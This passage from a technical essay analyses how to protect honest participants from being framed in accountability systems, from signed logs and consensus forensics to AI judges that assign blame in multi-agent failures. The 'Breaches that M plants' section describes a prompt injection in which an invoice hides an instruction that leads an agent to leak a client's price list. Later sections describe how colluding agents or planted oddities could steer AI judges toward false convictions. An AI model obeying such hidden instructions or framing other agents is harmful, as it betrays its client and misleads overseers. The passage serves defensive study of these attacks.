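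*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) moves this protection into the network card. The card numbers each outgoing message and adds a code computed from the message, the number, the card's identity and a secret key. The receiving card accepts a message only if the code is correct and the number is next in sequence. The design's security depends on just 2,114 lines of hardware code, and the researchers checked a model of its protocols with an automated prover.

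They then rebuilt PeerReview on this design for a small streaming system with one witness, which audited the source after every message it sent. The audits took 17 microseconds, about a quarter of the total delay. With audits on, versions that used the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors had 3.7 to 5.4 times as much delay as this system. The researchers didn't have enough cards for all their servers, so they simulated the cards' delays in software, and the results are estimates of how a real installation would perform.

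These cards improve completeness more than accuracy, since a correct node wouldn't fork its log anyway. They do make A's key harder to steal, because malicious software on A's computer can't read it from the card. But that software could still use the card to send messages in A's name, and the design would then count A as faulty. Giantsidi and colleagues say their method can't convert systems with non-deterministic specifications, so that limit remains.

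The cards could weaken A's protection in one respect. In PeerReview, only A has the key that creates its signatures, so M would have to steal that key from A to forge them. In TNIC, the two cards in a connection share a secret key, so M's card contains the key that authenticates A's messages to M. Only the hardware stops M from using it to forge a message from A. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the card's physical packaging are trustworthy. If M extracted the key from its own card, it could frame A even if A had made no mistake.

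## Proofs that no coalition can convict an honest participant

PeerReview protects a correct A because M can't forge A's signature and A never signs anything that would prove a breach. Cryptographers make this kind of argument precise by describing a game between M and a referee, which M wins by framing A. The system is non-frameable if M's chance of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks toward zero very quickly as keys get longer.

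### The game

Suppose J accepts only one kind of accusation, consisting of two different votes that the same node has signed for the same round. The game has four steps:

1. The referee creates a pair of keys for A and gives M the public one. M controls every other participant and knows all their secrets.
2. M sends A any messages it likes and sees the replies. A follows its protocol, which allows one vote per round.
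3. M submits an accusation against A.
4. M wins if the accusation passes J's check.

To win, M needs valid signatures from A on two different votes for one round. A has signed at most one of them, so at least one signature is forged. A formal proof presents this argument as a reduction, a method for using any successful framer to break the signature scheme.

Imagine a forger F that has A's public key but not the secret one. F can ask a signing service to sign messages of its choice, and it succeeds if it produces a valid signature on a message the service never signed. F takes the referee's place in the game and calls the service whenever A has to vote, so M sees exactly what it would see in a real game. If M submits a winning accusation, F picks out the vote that the service didn't sign and hands it in. F therefore succeeds at least as often as M:

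Pr(M frames A) ≤ Pr(F forges a signature)

If M can choose its victim from *N* honest agents, F has to guess which one to impersonate, and the bound becomes *N* times as large. With a million agents and a forgery chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, M's chance of framing anyone is at most about 2⁻⁸⁰.

The bound doesn't depend on how many accomplices M has. M also chooses what to send A, so the theorem covers every provocation that M can deliver as a message. But the theorem holds only because a correct node never votes twice in a round. Suppose J instead used image scoring and convicted any agent that had signed a refusal. M could ask for help under an identity with a bad reputation, collect A's signed refusal and win without forging anything. A system can be non-frameable only if its proofs describe acts that a correct node never performs, whatever it receives.

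### An honest server among dishonest users

Encrypted messaging apps often rely on a server to give users a directory of each other's public keys. A dishonest server could show different users different directories, so systems usually publish a fingerprint of the directory where everyone can read it. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) replaces this public notice with the users' own contact lists. In every period, or epoch, each user signs the fingerprint they received, and the server has to forward the signed fingerprint to that user's contacts and their contacts.

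Here the server is the party that M might want to frame, and M may control every user. A valid accusation must carry the server's own signature and take one of three forms:

- a directory entry whose proof of inclusion fails against the server's own fingerprint
- two different fingerprints for the same epoch
- two notices that the same user has replaced a key, less than five epochs apart

An honest server never signs two different fingerprints for the same epoch, an invalid proof, or a key replacement that comes too soon after the last one, so M would have to forge a signature to frame it. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that M's chance of framing the server is no higher than the chance of forging one of its signatures. They disclose that an AI model drafted this proof and that they revised it by hand.

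The server signs everything it sends a user in one epoch as a single unit. If it signed the parts separately, M could put an entry from one epoch next to a fingerprint from another, and the inclusion proof would fail even though every part was genuine.

Protecting users from the server takes many assumptions that protecting an honest server doesn't. Everyone must be online in every epoch, the network of contacts can't change, and contacts must start with each other's correct keys. M may compromise at most one user in any neighbourhood, and that user's device must keep following the protocol. Kucherenko and colleagues accept that the protocol isn't ready for immediate use.

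### Accusations that reveal a name

Anonymity makes framing harder to prevent. In a group signature scheme, anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only an authority called the opener can find out which member. If J cannot check the opener's claim, a corrupt opener can name A as the author of a message that M signed. The danger is greater if an authority also hands out the members' keys, because it can then sign as A.

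Bellare, Shi and Zhang dealt with both problems in 2005. In their model, A creates its own secret when it joins, and the authority that admits members never learns it. The opener must publish a proof along with the name, and anyone can check the proof with a public procedure called Judge. In their non-frameability game, M holds the keys of both authorities and of every other member. M wins if Judge accepts a proof that A signed a message it never signed. A corrupt opener can still reveal A as the signer of a message that A did sign, which destroys A's anonymity but doesn't frame A.

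*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) is a newer scheme for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared AI model and send in updates without revealing their data. Registered clients take part anonymously, and the scheme identifies a client only after repeated faults. Two servers, called aggregators, jointly check that each update stays within a size limit, though neither sees the whole update. A client commits a fault if both aggregators reject its update or if it submits twice in one round.

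Each client has a secret number *u*. In every round, the system derives a new public value *ĝ* from that round's details, and the client's pseudonym is *ĝ*ᵘ. This power is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly recover *u* from it, because that would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. A client that submits twice in the same round uses the same pseudonym both times, but its pseudonyms from different rounds look unrelated.

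After a confirmed fault, a committee reveals a different value, *g*ᵘ, which is the same in every round, so the client's faults can be counted in a public log. Once the count reaches a limit, another committee can help identify the client. The delay is useful because an oversized update may be an accident.

In VeilFL's non-frameability game, M controls all the other clients and the network, and sees everything one aggregator sees. It can have A make one submission per round. M wins if the log confirms a fault that leads to A's value of *g*ᵘ. Mishra and colleagues consider three ways to do this:

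- M makes a faulty submission in A's name. The submission has to include a proof that its author knows *u*, so M could be used to compute a discrete logarithm.
- M creates a duplicate. A submits only once per round, so M must have made the other submission, which again requires *u*.
- M gets the aggregators to reject a submission that A really made. Honest aggregators accept it, so M has to forge their signatures or find different private data with the same hash.

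The last argument assumes that both aggregators follow the protocol and don't collude. The log can't repeat their check because it never receives the private data. If both aggregators signed a false rejection, the log would record a fault against A, and A would have no public evidence to refute it. VeilFL therefore protects A from any coalition of clients, but not from one that includes both aggregators. The argument about duplicates is stronger, because even dishonest aggregators couldn't make a second submission without knowing *u*.

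### Conflicting decisions

Groups of computers that keep copies of the same data, such as a bank's ledger, use consensus protocols to agree on each change. With the usual *n* = 3*f* + 1 nodes, of which up to *f* may be faulty, a decision needs signatures from a quorum of 2*f* + 1. If two conflicting decisions both have a quorum, the number of nodes that signed both is at least

(2*f* + 1) + (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

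With four nodes, *f* is 1 and a quorum is 3. Suppose M controls two of the nodes and persuades A to accept decision *x* while B accepts decision *y*:

| Node | Signed *x* | Signed *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| B | no | yes |
| M's first node | yes | yes |
| M's second node | yes | yes |

Anyone who collects both sets of signatures can expose M's two nodes. A and B each signed once, so nobody can use the same proof against them. If M also controlled B, it could approve *y* with its own three nodes, and B would escape because it never signed *x*. A would still be safe. M can't split the group with only one node, since at least two must sign both decisions. The proof therefore appears only after more nodes have turned bad than the protocol can tolerate.

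Most protocols take several rounds, and a correct node may change its vote in a later round if the rules allow it. M could then present the two legitimate votes as a contradiction. To prevent this, each vote has to name its round, and a node that changes its vote may also have to show the messages that justified the change.

*Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) describes Polygraph, a consensus protocol that uses this overlap to produce undeniable evidence against at least *f* + 1 nodes whenever honest nodes decide differently. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng and colleagues, 2021) examines whether existing protocols also leave such evidence, and finds that this depends heavily on small design choices. The protocol PBFT leaves usable evidence with public-key signatures, but not with codes based on shared secret keys, because the recipient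 could have produced such a code itself.

Freitas de Souza and colleagues go on to remove the exposed nodes, add new ones and merge the conflicting versions of the data. They require that nobody can feasibly construct a valid accusation against a node that is correct or has merely crashed. In their design, each node's secret signing key changes over time while its public key stays the same, and the node destroys its old secret keys. An attacker who steals A's current key can't sign messages with earlier dates. M therefore couldn't forge a second version of an old log entry, but could still sign new messages as A.

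Several blockchains add a financial penalty called slashing. Each validator puts down a deposit, and anyone can submit a proof that a validator signed conflicting votes. The validator then loses some or all of its deposit.

### Silence and incomplete logs

M can also attack consensus without signing anything twice. If M's two nodes out of four stop answering, A and B can't reach a quorum of three, so the group decides nothing and J has no signatures that prove a fault. VeilFL likewise records no fault if an aggregator withholds its signature. In Fortress, a missing message leads a user to check with a contact outside the server's channels, but doesn't by itself prove anything.

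J might try to fill such gaps with records kept by other nodes. Cogo and Bessani (2019), in *Auditable Register Emulations*, proved that relying on such records can force a choice between catching every offender and protecting every innocent party. In their model, a system splits a file into pieces and spreads them over *n* stores, and a reader needs *τ* pieces to recover the file. Each store logs who asked for its piece. Up to *f* stores are faulty and may hide real requests or invent false ones. The auditor can wait for only *n* − *f* logs because faulty stores may never answer.

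Completeness here means that the auditor reports everyone who obtained enough pieces to read the file. Strong accuracy means that it never reports a correct reader who obtained too few. Suppose there are six stores, one of them faulty, and a reader needs four pieces to read the file. Reader M gets pieces from stores 1 to 4 and reads it. A writer then starts to replace the file, but the new version reaches only stores 1, 4 and 6. When reader A asks for the file, it gets old pieces from stores 2, 3 and 5, which is one too few. The auditor hears from every store except store 4.

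| Store | Record of M reading the old file | Record of A reading the old file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | hidden | invented |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (not heard from) | yes, but out of the auditor's reach | no |
| 5 | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no |
| Records the auditor sees | 2 | 4 |

M has only two visible records and A has four, so any threshold low enough to catch M also reports A. In general, a real reader may leave only *τ* − 2*f* visible records, while a reader who got too few pieces may have as many as *τ* + *f* − 1. No threshold separates the two cases, and adding stores doesn't help.

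Honest readers can sign their requests, which stops a faulty store from accusing a reader who never made one. Each signed request also has to say which version the reader wants, because otherwise a faulty store can attach it to the wrong version.

The impossibility applies when a read takes a single exchange of messages. Cogo and Bessani show that both guarantees become possible if the system handles all reads and writes in one agreed order, or if readers first find out which version is current and then request its pieces. With the two-step method, a reader can also name the version in its signed request, so a faulty store can't use that request as evidence of anything else. PeerReview avoids the dilemma by convicting A only on A's own signed log.

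### What counts as a fair verdict

In 2010, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt proposed an influential definition of a fair verdict, meant to apply to any protocol. In their definition, a judge makes statements about who misbehaved. The judge is fair if its statements are true except with negligible probability, and complete if it makes a strong enough statement whenever the protocol fails to reach its goal.

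When two logs conflict, as in the CLARINET example, J may only be able to conclude that A or M cheated. If M cheated, this statement is true and therefore fair, but a reputation system that penalises both suspects still harms A. To protect A, J must penalise only agents that it can individually identify as cheaters.

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes base blame on causes instead. As Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, explain, a group of participants is to blame for a violation if:

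1. the violation happened, and everyone in the group deviated from the protocol
2. the same violation would still have happened if all the other deviating participants had behaved honestly
3. no smaller group within it meets the first two conditions

In one example, a manager can access a customer database alone, while employees need two signatures. If two employees sign a request and leak the data, they are jointly to blame, because neither could have done it alone. If the manager and one employee both misbehave and the data leaks, only the manager is to blame.

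In that last case, the employee may also have broken the rules, but this made no difference to the leak. PeerReview would expose any such breach that left evidence. The causal definition suits a judge deciding who should pay for the damage, but someone assessing reputations would probably want to know about the employee too, since the same breach might contribute to a leak next time if another signature were available.

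The causal account also requires J to consider what would have happened otherwise. Morio and Künnemann note that researchers disagree about which hypothetical cases are relevant. J could consider only cases in which the protocol runs through the same steps, or all cases that lead to the same kind of violation, and these choices can produce different verdicts.

Morio and Künnemann break the definition into conditions that a computer can check. One of them, uniqueness, requires that J blame only dishonest participants. They built the checks into Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, and made them work for protocols with any number of participants. But their model counts a participant as dishonest once the attacker has its secrets. If M steals A's key and uses it to leak the data, a verdict against A can satisfy uniqueness even though A's owner did nothing wrong.

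### Honest operators and faulty nodes

An owner can also get an honest node convicted without any theft. In April 2023, Ethereum slashed 11 validators that the company RockLogic was running for Lido, a service that pools customers' deposits. According to Lido, the same validator keys had been active in two of RockLogic's clusters at once. The two copies signed conflicting votes, as a validator trying to split the blockchain would. At the time, slashing immediately cost a validator about one thirty-second of its balance and forced it to leave.

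The proofs were valid because these nodes voted twice in one round, which a correct node never does. As with an accidental fork in PeerReview, an honest operator was unintentionally running faulty nodes. The other systems have similar risks. A VeilFL client that crashes and builds a new submission for the same round, instead of resending the old one, creates a real duplicate. A Fortress server that restores an old backup could sign two fingerprints for one epoch.

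Ethereum's penalties make some allowance for accidents. Each validator loses more if others commit the same offence at around the same time, up to its whole deposit when about a third of all deposits are involved. The penalty scales this way because splitting the blockchain requires at least a third of the votes. A few validators that double-sign on their own can't split it, and are more likely to have made a mistake. But a large operator's mistake can affect many validators at once, which makes it look more like an attack.

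Operators can reduce the risk of signing conflicting votes by recording every vote before signing it and refusing to sign any vote that conflicts with the record. Two machines that use the same key have to share this record, or each could sign a vote that conflicts with the other's. An operator can also have a new machine listen for a while before it votes, to check that no other machine is using the same key. The validator misses some votes in the meantime, but on Ethereum this normally costs far less than slashing.

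M could exploit a backup system to make A vote twice. Suppose A's operator keeps a second machine that takes over when the first stops responding. M floods the first machine with traffic until the backup starts, then stops the flood, and both machines vote with A's key. If the rule is that no key may sign two votes, A has broken it, even though M caused the double vote, and J's entry is correct. But M has framed A if J is supposed to record attempts to split the blockchain. The two signatures are the same whether A tried to split the blockchain or M caused an accident, so J would need other evidence, such as the time of the flood, to tell which happened.

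## Where proof ends and an AI judge must interpret

A voting protocol leaves J few questions like the one about A's double vote, because almost everything that matters in it is a message. J faces many more with AI agents, which negotiate, write and act on documents from strangers. Anyone who hopes to give these agents PeerReview's protection against framing has to rely on an argument like this:

1. A signed log can hold everything an agent does.
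2. A specification settles what counts as correct conduct.
3. A replay of the log reproduces what a correct agent would have done.
4. An agent defects exactly when it breaks the specification.

For AI agents, each of these premises is only partly true. If they were all fully true, an honest agent would pass every replay, and nobody could construct a proof against it.

### Facts that never reach the log

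The first premise fails for reports about the outside world, which PeerReview can't check. If A runs a weather station, M could frame it by pointing a fan at the sensor. A's log would prove that A reported a gale, and perhaps that the sensor gave a high reading. A replay would show A's software working correctly.

Haeberlen and colleagues note that detecting a false report takes additional information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image. How much this helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a gale and a breeze are equally likely, each station is wrong one time in twenty, and two neighbours report a breeze while A reports a gale. If the three stations err independently, the chance that A is right is 5 per cent. If both neighbours copy the same feed, they count as one source, and the chance is 50 per cent. M can corrupt that one feed and make A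 look almost certainly wrong to a J who thinks the neighbours are independent.

AI agents often report events, such as a parcel arriving or a customer approving a price. An agent's signature proves that it made the claim, but the judge needs other witnesses to find out whether the claim is true.

### The letter and the spirit of a norm

A replay compares A with its reference software, so it enforces only the rules in that software. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. In one of their examples, users of a shared storage system declare how much space they will contribute. No audit can expose a freeloader who declares zero if the protocol allows it, but an audit can expose anyone who refuses to store a minimum amount that the protocol requires.

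Their lending protocol has a similar gap, because no rule limits how long a client may keep the units it borrowed. M can borrow everything A has and keep it for months. Other nodes may suspect M, but they have no proof against it. Meanwhile A's other clients wait for units that A doesn't have. A replay would clear A, but a client that judges A by its own experience may still conclude that A is useless.

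Designers can often close such a gap by adding a rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of deadlock, in which nodes wait for each other forever. An audit can't resolve a deadlock that the protocol allows, but if designers change the protocol so that only a violation can cause one, an audit will find the culprit. New rules also give M new limits to exploit. If loans may last a week, M can return the units after six days and borrow them again, while an honest borrower will break the rule if its connection fails on the seventh day.

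Many norms for AI agents are written in ordinary language, which makes violations harder to prove. A client may tell agent A to answer reasonable questions about an order and to keep trade secrets private. No reference software determines which questions are reasonable, and two honest readers can disagree about whether a delivery date gives away a trade secret.

J can keep PeerReview's tamper-evident record but judge it differently. For example, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could check Internet routing records directly against formal specifications, and that a court could inspect an electronic voting system's record if somebody contested an election. An AI judge that reads a signed log would be another way to judge the record. M still couldn't alter A's entries, but J would lose the guarantee of never exposing a correct node. An AI judge has to balance false alarms against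 missed attacks, as do the heuristic intrusion detection systems that Haeberlen and colleagues contrast with PeerReview.

### Replaying a language model

PeerReview can save the random-number seed, the time of each event and the order in which parallel jobs finished, so that a replay follows the same path. J could replay a language model this way if it had the exact model, software and settings, but companies often keep their models private and eventually retire them. Even with the same model and seed, small rounding differences between computers can change one word, and every later word depends on it.

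Exact replay would then flag honest agents as defectors. If each of A's decisions has an independent 99 per cent chance of coming out the same way on replay, a log of 200 decisions has only a 13 per cent chance of matching throughout.

J could relax the test and measure how often the model gives a reply like A's, but the replay would then be statistical evidence and no longer a proof. If such a reply appears in 400 of 1,000 replays, it is clearly normal for that model. If it never appears, A's owner might have altered A, or J's copy of the model might just differ from A's.

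M can exploit A's rare mistakes by sending many requests. If A wrongly refuses one good customer in a thousand, 1,000 requests give M a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such refusal, which M can then show to J. The refusal is genuine, but J would badly misjudge A without seeing the other 999 replies.

It is still more practical to log the model's replies as inputs and replay only the software around the model. If the company running the model also signed each reply, A's owner couldn't write a message by hand and blame the model for it.

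### Breaches that M plants

M can also cause a real breach through what it sends A. Suppose A's client has forbidden it to share a price list. M sends A an invoice with a hidden instruction to attach the price list to the reply, and A does so. The signed log then proves that A broke its client's rule.

A replay could nevertheless clear A. PeerReview treats whatever the reference software does as correct. If J uses A's own model as the reference and feeds it the same invoice, the copy will probably leak the price list too. A would then pass the replay even though it breached the client's norm. A can also fail the replay for doing what its client would have wanted, for example if its specification requires it to always answer a customer within an hour and it waits two hours to check whether an invoice is genuine.

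J's record should therefore say that A leaked the list after receiving M's invoice. A future client needs to know that A is vulnerable to this trick, but also that A didn't set out to betray anyone. If M signed the invoice, the signature proves that M sent the hidden instruction, so J can also record M's part in the leak. M can avoid this by putting the instruction on an unsigned web page. A can log what it read there, but can't prove that the text came from the page rather than from A's owner.

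Even with every signature, the log proves only that the invoice came before the leak. To decide whether the invoice caused the leak, J could run A's model many times with and without M's hidden line. If the model leaks the list in 900 of 1,000 runs with the line and in none without it, the cause is fairly clear. If it leaks the list in 40 runs with the line and 30 without it, the line may have made little difference.

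### How well AI judges assign blame

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges can find the agent responsible when a team of agents fails. They introduced the first widely used benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The judges' highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

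In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents themselves to work out who caused a failure. Each agent reviews its own part in the failure, then votes in private. In the full version, agents also read each other's reviews and question each other before voting. The researchers used 121 cases from Who&When and built a new benchmark called BLAME, which simulates a children's rehabilitation clinic (150 runs per model) and a trading firm with twelve agents (102 runs per model). They planted faults in the simulated runs, such as a doctor misreporting a patient's pain or an analyst inventing a scandal.

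The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the newest of the three models tested, identified exactly the right culprits.

| Test | One AI judge reads the whole log | Agents vote independently | Agents vote after reading each other's reviews | Agents also question each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Clinic | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Trading firm | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |

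Independent voting beat the single judge with all three models on all three tests, though one of the nine differences was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the voters, because their final verdict always contains the true number of culprits, while the single judge could name too many or none.

One analyst in the trading firm had a data feed that contained financial results from the future, a harmless flaw in the simulation. In runs where something else was at fault, the single judge wrongly blamed this analyst 42, 68 and 36 times out of 85, depending on the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the odd feed is a plausible reason. When the voting agents read each other's reviews, many kept the true culprit on their ballots but added this analyst, who then received at least as many votes as the culprit. M could use the same effect by planting something strange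 but harmless in A's work and mentioning it before the others vote.

*VerifyMAS* has the AI judge start with a possible error instead of an agent. The judge takes one type of error at a time and decides whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that somebody made it. It names an agent only if the log supports the claim. One test used Aegis-Bench, which covers six kinds of task and comes from a collection of about 9,500 automatically generated logs. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect both how many accusations are right and how many culprits the judge finds. The method raised GPT-4.1's score for naming agents from 37.5 to 49.5. But a charge such as "A stopped work without notice" has to get both the agent and the error right, and GPT-4.1's score for naming both rose only from 7.4 to 7.6. Even a specially trained model reached only 12.2.

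On Who&When, the same method lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for naming agents from 55.6 to 43.3 but slightly improved the scores for naming errors.

*BLADE* used 1,228 failed runs, some with natural failures and some with planted ones, to test its audits of how agents use information. Averaged over five groups of logs, the audits identified the right agent in 66.8 per cent of cases and the right step in 57.6 per cent. The same AI model scored 60.3 and 52.0 per cent when it read each log directly. If J had penalised every agent the audits identified, about a third of the penalties would have gone to the wrong agent.

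The audits label some decisions as breaches, for instance because an agent misread its source. In one group of logs with planted errors, 59.5 per cent of the labelled decisions were the decisive mistake. In Who&When, where failures occurred naturally, only 11.9 per cent were. Some of the others may have been real but less important mistakes. Still, an AI judge that treated the label as proof of responsibility for the failure would usually be wrong on natural logs.

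### Agents that try to shift the blame

Who&When contains only accidental failures. The planted faults in BLAME are closer to sabotage, and in one, an agent undermines its own role while appearing to fulfil it. Agents using the full POIROT procedure identified this saboteur in only 3 of 51 runs, but the saboteur made no special effort to shift the blame to another agent. None of these benchmarks appears to include an agent that alters the log, makes false accusations or otherwise tries to mislead the judge about who is responsible, so their scores are weak evidence of resistance to framing.

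A framer could exploit biases that already show up in honest tests. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain could report that a document was missing and say where it had gone missing. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95 per cent of cases, wherever the fault lay. The agents could leave the origin blank, but did so in at most 0.3 per cent of their reports. The study rejected the explanation that they were blaming others to clear themselves.

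The single judge in the clinic test had the opposite bias. For each model, 60 runs involved a fault by the doctor, who comes first in the process, and the judge identified the exact culprits in at most two of them. It usually blamed somebody later in the process or reported no fault. If M can learn which bias J has, M can use it to choose a position in the chain.

M could also vote. In the trading firm, after reviewing their own work, only about a third of the agents running on the smallest model cast a vote that included the true culprit, and most of the rest abstained. If M controlled four of the twelve agents, the other eight would at that rate cast fewer than three such votes on average, so M's four votes against A would usually win. Private voting stops honest agents from copying each other, but M's agents could still agree on a victim beforehand.

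Researchers could measure this by adding a culprit that has been told a judge will read the log and that benefits if the judge blames A. They would also need runs in which nothing went wrong, to see how often the judge still blames an agent.

### When several verdicts are defensible

All these scores assume that each failure has a correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Three experts independently read 289 failure logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. In one example, an agent team could reasonably have started by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expected a web search blamed a different step from one who thought code was acceptable.

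In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made AI judges look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as mistakes. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. A perfect match scores 1. On short logs, averaging 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and random guessing 0.31. On long logs, averaging 33 steps, it scored 0.44 and random guessing 0.13. The models do better than chance, but J needs much more than a good ranking of suspicious steps to convict an agent, especially on long logs.

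The experts' disagreement may also exaggerate the problem for reputation judges. The experts marked steps rather than agents, so two who chose different steps may have blamed the same agent. They received no guidance about which strategies were acceptable. Judges applying a written norm, such as the notice clause in A and M's agreement, would have less room to disagree. Some of the disagreement may be human error, which can't be separated from real differences of opinion using the study's figures.

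Contested verdicts are a poor basis for penalties. A developer repairing a system can check every flagged step and loses only time if a step turns out to be fine, but a reputation judge that penalises every flagged agent harms honest ones. If a third of competent judges would convict A, and M can take the case to five of them and publish only the worst verdict, M has an 87 per cent chance of getting a conviction, assuming the judges decide independently.

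When competent judges disagree about whether A defected, J would do better to leave A's score alone and record the disagreement. The community can then clarify the norm before the next case. If J instead reduced the penalty in proportion to the disagreement, A would lose a third of the usual amount whenever one judge in three blamed it. M could arrange one ambiguous case after another, and after nine of them A would have lost as much as it would for three proven defections. However, leaving scores alone in ambiguous cases also lets a real defector avoid a penalty, and its victim gets nothing.

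### Dividing the work between proof and judgement

Most accusations combine claims that J can prove with claims that need interpretation. J can separate them before an AI judge reads anything.

| Claim | What can prove it | What J still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A sent a particular message | A's signature | What the message meant and whether it was fair |
| M's invoice reached A before the leak | M's signature and A's unbroken log | Whether the invoice caused the leak |
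| A's software correctly handled the model's reply | A replay with that reply as an input | Whether the model should have given that reply |
| A signed two votes in one round | The two signed votes | Whether A's owner made a mistake, planned it or was under attack |
| A offered less storage than the minimum | A's signed declaration | Whether A had a good excuse |
| A reported a gale that never happened | Nothing in A's log | Which outside witnesses are reliable and independent |

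The AI judge should treat the proved claims as fixed. If A's signed notice is in the log, the judge should accept that A gave notice, whatever its impression of A's tone or general character. If M's accusation depends on a message without a valid signature from A, the judge can discard the message before its wording influences anyone.

The remaining questions should be narrow. "Did A's notice meet the requirement in entry 1?" leaves the judge less room for error than "Who was to blame?" The answer "the log doesn't show" should always be available, although the tests with missing documents suggest that some models will rarely choose it unprompted. Several judges should answer each question before they see each other's verdicts. Combining models from different companies gave In and colleagues their best rankings, and those models disagreed with each other more than repeated runs of one model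 did.

J should also record whether each verdict rests on proof or interpretation. PeerReview can expose a node permanently because anyone can recheck the proof. An interpretation may change when a new witness appears or a better model reads the log, so J should keep the evidence and let A reopen the case.

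## How much proof a judge should require

Once J has separated the proved claims from the rest, it has to decide how sure it must be about the rest before it marks A as a defector. Let *p* be the probability that A defected, given everything J knows. Let *F* be the cost of a false conviction and *D* the cost of a missed defection. If J convicts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it acquits, the expected cost is *pD*. Convicting is the better choice when

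(1 − *p*)*F* < *pD*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*)

J should therefore convict when the probability of guilt is above 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and above 90 per cent if a false conviction is nine times as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts and gives rough probabilities for three legal standards of proof. The last column of the table shows the ratio *F*/*D* that would justify each standard.

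| Standard | Used for | Probability | *F*/*D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | above 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to a hospital | about 75–80% | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | about 95% | 19 |

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that some surveys of judges have found they put reasonable doubt close to this threshold.

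The ratio of missed defections to false convictions depends on the mix of cases, which J doesn't control. A threshold of 91 per cent therefore doesn't guarantee ten missed defections for every false conviction, as *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) points out. Suppose J applies this threshold to 100 cases. If each accused is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, J convicts them all and can expect five false convictions and no missed defections. If each is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, J acquits them all and can expect 80 missed defections and no false convictions.

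### Evidence that attackers can fake

Suppose 500 out of 10,000 agents are defectors. One kind of evidence, say a complaint with a log extract attached, turns up against 90 per cent of defectors and 2 per cent of honest agents. That makes 450 defectors and 190 honest agents, so an agent with this evidence against it has a 450/640, or about 70 per cent, chance of being a defector. A judge that considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad should convict, but one that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should not.

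Now suppose attackers pick 5 per cent of the honest agents at random and produce the same evidence against them. They frame 475 agents, about ten of whom would have had evidence against them anyway. The evidence now points to about 656 honest agents and the same 450 defectors, so the chance that an agent with evidence against it is guilty falls to about 41 per cent. Another 43 per cent of the agents with evidence against them were framed, and 16 per cent were implicated by chance. A judge who considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad should no longer convict on this evidence.

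The drop is easier to see in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears against defectors than against honest agents. If a share *π* of agents are defectors, J should convict when

likelihood ratio > (*F*/*D*) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

If 5 per cent of agents are defectors, and condemning an honest agent is as bad as clearing a defector, a judge should condemn an agent only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to come from a defector as from an honest agent. The attack lowers this ratio from 45 to 13. Attackers need to frame only 2.8 per cent of honest agents to lower it to 19.

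J can't estimate the ratio from past accidents alone. J also has to ask how often somebody would deliberately produce this evidence against an honest agent, just as a model of an alcohol test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the possibility that the police officer lied about the result. The answer depends largely on how expensive or difficult the evidence is to fake. A false rating on the ERC-8004 registry costs a few cents at most, while forging a signature is practically impossible.

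The number of attackers also depends on J's standard of proof. Suppose M can fake the evidence for $1 and gains $10 if J convicts A. If J always convicts on this evidence, M and others like it will frame their rivals until the evidence is no longer reliable enough to justify a conviction. If J never convicts on it, nobody will fake it, and it becomes reliable enough again.

In equilibrium, J convicts one time in ten, so that M just breaks even. Attackers also frame 2.8 per cent of honest agents, which makes J indifferent between convicting and acquitting. On average, J then does no better than if it had ignored the evidence.

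J can avoid this problem by committing to a smaller penalty. If the penalty is so small that M gains less than $1 from A's conviction, M has no reason to fake the evidence, and the evidence is again right 70 per cent of the time. J can then reserve heavy penalties for evidence that would cost M more to fake than it could gain. This doesn't stop an attacker that frames A out of spite, and a small penalty also deters fewer real defectors.

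### Kaplow's objection

The threshold rule takes everyone's behaviour as given. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the standard of proof should instead depend on how it changes people's behaviour.

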